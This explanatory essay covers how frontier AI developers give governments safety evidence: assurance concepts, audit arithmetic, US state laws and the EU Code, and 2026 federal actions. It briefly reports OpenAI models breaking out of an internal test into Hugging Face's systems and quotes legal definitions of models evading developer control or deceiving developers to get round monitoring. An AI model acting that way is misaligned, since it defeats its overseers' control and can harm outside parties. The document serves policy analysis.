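# How AI developers without a sectoral regulator can give policymakers credible evidence of safety

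## Why general-purpose AI developers have to prove their safety to governments

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that can draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, which policymakers call frontier models. Governments want to know whether these models are safe, but in most countries no public body is responsible for examining the companies' evidence, so the companies have to convince governments by other means. This work is usually called assurance, which means giving people outside a company evidence they can check, so that they have good reason to be confident that a safety claim is true.

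### What a sectoral regulator does

Makers of aircraft, medicines and bank products deal with a sectoral regulator, a public body that supervises safety in one industry. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a medicine, and its *Development & Approval Process* sets out the steps. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on people, and sends the results to the FDA. The agency's physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the data and the proposed label, but the agency usually runs no tests of its own. It generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, in case chance or bias produced the result of the first, and approves the drug only if the benefits outweigh the known risks for the intended patients. It approves some drugs for serious conditions early, on weaker evidence,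 and can withdraw the approval if later trials don't confirm the benefit.

A drug company produces the evidence, but the regulator decides what counts as evidence and can refuse approval. The claim under review is also narrow, covering a specific drug for a specific condition in a specific group of patients.

Governments acquired many of these powers only after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that the United States began requiring drugs to be approved before sale only after a 1937 disaster with the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential unless the federal government set and improved safety standards.

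### Why a general-purpose model falls between regulators

Sectoral regulation fits general-purpose models badly, partly because their developers work upstream of every sector. The same model may be used in a bank's lending tool and a hospital's note-taking software. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training, that every system built on it inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. A banking supervisor who examines the lending tool learns how it handles lending but does not find out whether the same model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

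*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how downstream companies now depend on a handful of upstream providers for models, data and computing power, far more than they did when each AI system had one task. This dependence is already visible in British finance, where a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's conduct regulator for finance, found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at financial firms (Wraight, 2026).

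The FDA asks whether a product is safe for its intended use. That question also has no single answer for a general-purpose model, because the developer does not know most of the uses. Frontier models also change after release, whereas an approved drug keeps the same molecule. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in American Banker, notes that vendors update these models continuously and argues that banks need new ways to manage them. Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding could become misleading within days or weeks of the auditor's visit.

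A model can also cause harm before it is sold. Approval regimes mostly apply when a company wants to bring a product to market, but a developer can run a powerful model internally for months, and some models may never be released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the incident. One of the models was a pre-release version, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, so a regulator that reviewed models only at launch would not yet have examined it.

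Meanwhile, regulators still supervise the organisations that use the models. A hospital answers to its health regulator for the care it gives, whatever software its doctors consult. The supervision of banks is better documented. US bank regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for overseeing their vendors, according to the law firm Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that examiners now ask how lenders use AI in areas such as credit and sanctions screening, whether staff can shut a system down, whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards, and what the bank would do if a vendor suffered a safety breach. The bank therefore has to answer for a model that another company trained, and may know little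 about how it was trained.

Even banks have little written guidance on generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its advice on models with two other agencies in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers models that banks buy from vendors. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents that act on their own because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they would ask for information first.

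The best available measure of how general this pattern is comes from Schwab and colleagues, who coded 382 provisions in the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, as of July 2026. Of these provisions, 97 were sector-specific. Only 25 of the 97 applied to companies that provide AI, and only four, none of them enforceable, concerned evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Every enforceable sectoral provision applied to a system already running inside a supervised organisation. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Their sample excludes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, so it doesn't cover the US state laws that now place some duties on developers directly.

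One explanation for why sectoral rules work is that firms expect their regulator to follow up. When a financial regulator sends guidance to its licensees, they expect the regulator to raise it at the next supervisory meeting, even if the guidance has no statutory force. Model developers outside the EU typically have no such meetings.

Financial regulators have begun to oversee the technology companies that supply banks. In July 2026 the UK's three financial regulators gained joint oversight of the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements with suppliers, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the list had grown to nine by November.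 Stanciuc's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (2026) reports that the official, Sheldon Mills, said Britain should review whether general-purpose models themselves need regulating. On 2 December officials in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers could come under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

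That would narrow the gap, but probably only on operational resilience, which covers whether a supplier's service keeps running and how far a failure would spread through the financial system. A model could satisfy a supervisor on resilience and still be able to give dangerous help to someone who wants to make a weapon.

### What there is to assure

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using a few words loosely. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between them in a way that works well in practice.

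An evaluation is any activity that measures some property of a model or of a company's practices. Asking a model 2,000 questions about dangerous pathogens and scoring the answers is an evaluation, even if nobody has made a claim about the result. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. If a developer says it ran the pathogen test on the same version of the model that it later released, someone can verify this by comparing the version in the test logs with the released one. In an audit, a qualified outside party systematically examines a company's records, systems and claims against a stated standard, usually by evaluating some things and verifying others. Most companies evaluate and verify their own work, but under this definition a company cannot audit itself.

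Evidence of safety can be about a model's behaviour, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do when asked. It can also be about a safeguard around the model, such as a filter on harmful requests or the security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Or it can be about the company's decision process, including who approves a release, what test results they must see first, and whether anyone can stop a release or ever has.

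Good evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model may refuse nearly every harmful request in a laboratory test while its weights are stored on a poorly secured server. A filter may work perfectly this month at a company whose managers would overrule the safety team the next time a rival announced a launch. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

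Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that third-party assessors mostly measured models' capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. Assessors seldom looked at safeguards or at how companies govern risk. This imbalance is awkward for policymakers because developers replace their models every few months, while the companies' decision process carries over from one model to the next.

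### Why a developer's word is not enough

A developer knows whether it follows its own safety process, but a policymaker cannot find out by using the product. Published documents give policymakers limited help because, as Brundage and colleagues note, they rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of how a model might assist a biological attack would help an attacker.

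Even the developer may not fully understand what its model can do or what risks the model creates outside the company, and an outside evaluator can sometimes discover things the developer missed. The company's own conduct presents a different problem, because someone inside already knows what the staff did and outsiders need a reason to believe them.

Suppose two developers sell models of similar ability. One spends six extra weeks testing each release, while the other skips most of that work but makes the same safety claims. A ministry that cannot tell them apart has to treat them alike, so the careful firm gains no advantage from its extra testing and comes under pressure to cut it. If it does, the average standard falls and the ministry has good reason to trust every developer a little less, which further reduces the reward for being careful. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage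 and colleagues argue that frontier AI is prone to it because responsible developers bear higher costs, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less.

Because there are so few frontier developers, they are more likely to all stay in the market and each do slightly less testing than to split as in the textbook "market for lemons", where the good sellers leave. Concern for reputation discourages this, since a company stands to lose a great deal if the public catches it making a false claim about safety, but it only works if someone is able to detect false claims.

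A firm's statement that it follows its safety process should not change a policymaker's estimate of whether it does, because a firm that did not follow the process would say the same thing. A policymaker who thought it 60% likely that the firm followed its process should still think it 60% likely after hearing the statement.

Now an auditor examines the firm. Suppose that audits of this kind pass 95% of firms that follow their process and 40% of firms that do not. It is easiest to picture 100 firms like this one. Sixty follow the process, and 57 of them pass. Forty do not, and 16 of them pass anyway. That makes 73 passes, of which 57 are deserved:

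(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.73 ≈ 78%

A pass therefore raises the policymaker's estimate of the chance that the firm follows its process from 60% to 78%. A fail would be much stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 11%, because only 3 of the 27 failing firms follow their process.

Nearly all the room for improvement lies in the 40%. If auditors passed every compliant firm instead of 95% of them, a pass would be worth 79%, which is hardly a change. Making the audit harder for non-compliant firms does far more:

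| Share of non-compliant firms that pass | Policymaker's estimate after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 99% |

Safety evidence is persuasive only to the extent that a non-compliant firm would find it hard to produce. Economists call such evidence a costly signal, but expense alone doesn't make it persuasive. A polished 200-page safety report costs a careless firm about as much as a careful one, so it does little to tell them apart. Letting an outsider pick any release decision from the past year and inspect its records would take a careful firm some staff time, but it could ruin a careless one.

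The example leaves out several things, including how much the starting figure matters. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 37% after the same pass. To bring that person up to 78%, the auditors would have to use an examination that fewer than 7% of non-compliant firms could pass. This may explain why an audit that satisfies a developer's friends does little to persuade its critics.

A second pass also adds less than it seems to. If the two auditors' mistakes were independent, two passes would raise the original policymaker's confidence to 89%. If both auditors relied on the same company-supplied documents, the second pass might add almost nothing.

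The 40% is also an assumption. It would be hard to measure, because that would require auditing firms already known to break their own rules and counting how many the audits missed. The calculation also covers only whether a firm follows its process, and a firm can faithfully follow a poor one.

Policymakers can sometimes learn from a firm's refusal to supply evidence. Suppose a policymaker thinks a firm is 60% likely to be compliant, and that 80% of compliant firms would volunteer for an audit but only 30% of non-compliant ones would. If the firm declined, the policymaker would lower that estimate to 30%. This depends on audits being available and affordable. While few firms undergo them, a firm can offer plenty of innocent reasons for declining. Brundage and colleagues add that audits always cost something, and that when only some firms volunteer, those firms are at a disadvantage.

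### Why developers supply evidence anyway

California, New York, Illinois and the EU legally require some developers to document how they manage severe risks. A government can also hold up a model, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used an export-control directive against two of Anthropic's models. A developer with persuasive evidence has a better chance of getting permission to release. Evidence can also help developers win government contracts, since Brundage and colleagues expect audit results to count in procurement, especially with public agencies and regulated industries. Commercial customers want evidence too, and a bank whose examiner asks about its vendors will pass the questions on to them.

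Developers also hope to shape regulation, or to make it look unnecessary. Anthropic wrote a transparency framework and offered it to legislators as a model for state, federal or international law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its comparison of bills suggests that such efforts can succeed. The most demanding state proposals failed, including a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, while more modest bills that mirrored what companies already did became law. A developer that shows its practices early has some chance of seeing them become the legal standard, which gives it a motive to show the ones it finds easiest to maintain.

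## What the laws require developers to document and report

Three US states and the European Union now have laws that require developers of the most capable models to put safety evidence in writing. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. All of these laws specify which documents a developer must produce, who receives them and how quickly. They let a developer release a model without anyone's approval, which is the biggest difference from how the FDA regulates medicines.

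### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

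These duties concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms many users in separate incidents.

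The EU's criteria are broader. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. In a statement accompanying the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the EU code's drafters say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the threshold will soon be too low, because hundreds of models could pass it within a few years. California's legislature had a similar concern about its own definitions and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change them.

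Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign can show compliance by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other routes. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

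### The published framework

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks, what safeguards it applies and who decides on a release. The big companies were already publishing these frameworks before any law required it. In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA), the state's legislators acknowledged this practice but said they were acting partly because some companies' reporting was too patchy to protect the public.

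All three states require a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. In Illinois, where this duty starts on 1 January 2028, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
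3. applying safeguards in response to what those tests find
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new release report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
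8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running the company so that staff actually carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

California and New York require developers' frameworks to cover the same list of matters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical, and they nearly are. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording might help its attorney general when a developer's framework is vague.

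In the United States, frameworks go mainly to the public. No state office has to approve them, although New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services may make rules requiring developers to submit theirs. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Anyone can compare the framework with what the company does, and the state attorney general can sue a large developer that violates its own framework.

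Under the EU's Code, a developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Within five business days of finalising it, the developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The contents overlap with the American list, but the Code also has requirements that the states do not. A developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached, which could give officials some warning of a dangerous capability. It must describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. At least once a year, it must also assess its own conduct and record each time it departed from the framework and why.

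### The report at each release

The state laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in its system card, the report that most of these companies already publish with a new model.

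The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable, so that others can check claims about models more easily. Developers must publish release reports from January 2027, but these reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Developers will presumably use the framework they already publish for California.

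Summaries are limited as evidence because a reader learns that the company tested for biological risk and found it acceptable, but usually can't tell how hard the testers tried. A company may also publish the report when it releases the model, so a worried official can respond only after the public has access.

The EU's equivalent, the Model Report, is much fuller. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also give all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks.

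These samples may be the most useful part of the package. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model is bad at hacking, or that a broken tool stopped it from trying. An official who reads the transcripts may be able to tell which, and random selection makes it harder for the company to show only the flattering ones. But the company draws the sample itself, so the AI Office has to trust that the selection was random.

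The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim version that includes the justification, so here too officials may be reading the full evidence after release. The developer must normally send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something such as a serious incident undermines the original justification.

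The public sees much less of this, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where necessary. The American reports are less detailed than those EU regulators receive, but anyone can read them. A ministry outside the EU therefore gets only the American reports and any summaries published under the Code.

### Models in use inside the company

The states have gone further than the EU on models that a company uses but has not released. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, but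 in New York the office must agree to it.

The internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws, and each state must limit which staff can read them. The New York office may share them with other government bodies. California and Illinois let officials share incident reports with the federal government, but the clauses that allow this do not mention internal-use summaries, so a federal agency might not be able to obtain the summaries under them.

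The duty also covers only "any assessment", so a developer that did no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send. The developer would still have to explain in its framework how it manages internal risk, so it would look odd if it never sent a summary. But the state office would have to notice, and the reporting provisions don't give the office power to order an assessment or stop the internal use.

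In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code promises to use a model, even internally, only if it judges the risks acceptable, and its framework must cover internal use. But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A company that ran a powerful model internally for a year might send California four summaries without owing the AI Office a Model Report.

### Incident reports

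The state laws define a critical safety incident as any of the same four events. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. In the third, the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

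The threshold for mandatory reporting is high. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Booth reported that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the breach. The wording of the state laws is consistent with that account. Unless the breach injured someone or caused more than $1 billion in damage, it could have qualified as a reportable incident only under the definition about deception, which would require that the models had deceived OpenAI itself.

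Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most large developers operate in all three states, so from January 2027 they will probably work to the 72-hour limit.

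An incident report can consist of just the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. It goes to the same state offices as the internal-use summaries, and in Illinois also to the attorney general. Officials must review it and may share it with other parts of government. The provisions on incident reports don't give them power to inspect the company, although New York's office can make rules requiring more information after an incident. Each state will also publish anonymised annual figures, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The first editions may contain little, because the laws cover few companies and the threshold for reporting is high.

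The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

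Under these rules, developers must report an incident that causes even a single death, and they must report a cyberattack even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to earlier coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This is compatible with Booth's account if he meant public disclosure, since the Code requires a report only to officials.

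### Registration

New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement gives the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. Developers renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change. California has no such requirement.

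The statement contains no safety evidence, and the laws give the offices no safety grounds for refusing it, so filing one is not equivalent to obtaining a licence. It is still of modest use to policymakers because both offices must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Without a list, it can be hard to know whom the law covers, because companies do not always reveal how much computing power they used. California's legislators also recognised this difficulty, and they require the Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether outsiders can verify who falls within them.

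The EU requires earlier notice. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, which may be well before release.

### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
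| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500m | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Documents | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Same, plus registration every two years | Same, plus yearly registration and audit report | Framework, Model Report, incident reports, notification of new models |
| Recipient | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; office in Department of Financial Services | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary |
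| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Outside assessment required? | No, but must report any at release | No, but must report any at release | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | Yes, in model evaluations, with exceptions |

Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), written before Illinois acted, calls New York's law another unique state standard, citing its 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine seems closer to the truth about the documents themselves,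 because one framework and one system card could satisfy all three states. The remaining differences are mostly about deadlines and where to file.

### Developers set their own thresholds

None of these regimes sets the level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. A large developer in California decides for itself which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them and what to do if a model has them. It writes these decisions down, and the law then requires it to follow them.

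The case for letting developers write their own frameworks is that nobody knows the right thresholds. If a legislature banned the release of any model that scored above 70% on a particular biology test, within a year or so the test might be too easy to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, or researchers might find that it never predicted real help with a weapon. Amending the statute could take another year, during which companies would be spending effort on a test that no longer measured the risk. Developers can change their own frameworks faster, and they know more about their models than legislators do. The preamble to the EU's Code gives similar reasons, stating that the best methods are still unsettled and that a company deserves credit for achieving equal or better safety by more efficient means.

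Writing the threshold down early also has some value even when the company picks it, because it's much easier to decide that a worrying result is tolerable when the launch is a week away. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* stresses that companies must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and then stay below it.

The argument against letting developers write their own safety standards is that a developer can write a weak one and meet it. Suppose two companies have models that can talk an untrained person through about half the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. One company's framework requires strong safeguards once a model gives a novice significant help with any step. The other's requires them only once a model can guide a novice through the whole process. Only the first company has to add safeguards before releasing its model, but both can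 truthfully tell a minister that they have complied with the law.

The penalties may give companies more reason to keep their commitments vague. If an attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, every precise commitment is a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer will want to change "we will not release" to "we will consider whether to release". State law also allows a company to change its framework and publish the reasons up to 30 days later, without having to show that the new version is as strict as the old one. Outsiders can compare the versions and complain, but this helps somewhat only if the original wording was specific.

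The EU's Code partly addresses this objection. For the main risks, a developer's thresholds must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any level the model has reached. The developer must justify its claim that the thresholds keep risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards. It must also keep its framework at least in line with the state of the art, so a standard well below common practice would be hard to defend. Officials can challenge the justification and, if necessary, require the developer to reduce the risk.

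It makes sense for developers to draft their own safety frameworks, since legislators would otherwise have to guess what to require. But the state laws also largely let developers decide what is good enough, which is much harder to justify. A state can establish that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was adequate. Compliance with a weak framework is poor evidence of safety because careless developers can usually comply too.

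### When a federal standard can replace state law

All three states allow the federal government to take over some of this work. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports. If a state office designates a federal rule with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, a developer can follow that rule instead, though in New York it must send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

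Illinois goes further and would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act. The emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. Their incident reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois. They must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act. They must also require independent third-party audits of a large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least as strict as the state's.

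A developer that wants to use this route declares its intent to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer falls short, it has broken Illinois law, so the state can enforce the federal standard.

The audit condition is likely to be the hardest to satisfy. A federal guidance document that only encouraged companies to hire auditors would probably not qualify, because the act's wording is "requires."

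The conditions do not explicitly mention publishing a framework or a report at each release. A federal scheme with strict audits and confidential filings might therefore qualify, and developers who chose it might no longer have to publish under Illinois law. The agency could prevent this by interpreting "substantially equivalent" to require public documents.

### The EU AI Office's first months of enforcement

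The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it may request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also impose fines.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool, with formal powers for use when those talks are not enough. The dialogues are probably the closest thing general-purpose developers have to the supervisory meetings that make banks take guidance seriously. Their value depends on officials who can argue with the companies' engineers. When the Code came out in July 2025, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

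The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients and two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The number of recipients is less certain than the date, and many of them may have been asked only about copyright.

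On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall them in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

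All the steps reported so far are questions, which are the mildest step the AI Office can take and a reasonable way to begin. Even so, a request for specific documents backed by a legal penalty goes further than anything an American state office can send under its reporting rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in these first months will determine whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. A harder test would come if the AI Office thought a company's own risk thresholds were too lax and the company disagreed. The AI Office also has to wait for older models, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make those released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

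## What governments ask for without a binding law

A statute lets the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers. The US federal government has no such statute for frontier models, but it still obtained safety evidence in 2026. It invited companies to hand over models before release, used export controls to make one company withdraw models it had already released, and persuaded six companies to sign a public promise.

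### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release if the developer agrees, and this testing has been voluntary from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was good enough at hacking to be dangerous, and the White House began to want a more formal arrangement.

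On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above a threshold a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of these provisions authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

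Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), but only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped its staff attack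 Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound minor, but if its account of the testing is right, giving the government evidence early did not protect it from the directive.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet probably isn't an export at all. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival might train its own model on millions of those answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this reply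 is unconvincing because the same rules exempt finished software, which a determined engineer can also take apart. One company sued over the directive on 23 June.

While the two models were still unavailable, the government made a gentler request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios called it the first such request to an American developer before a launch. The next day, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told officials they were taking part. OpenAI also said that this kind of access process should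 not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users.

Commerce lifted the export controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) describes the deal as stronger cybersecurity safeguards and closer cooperation with the government. A week later, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

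### What the government has asked to see

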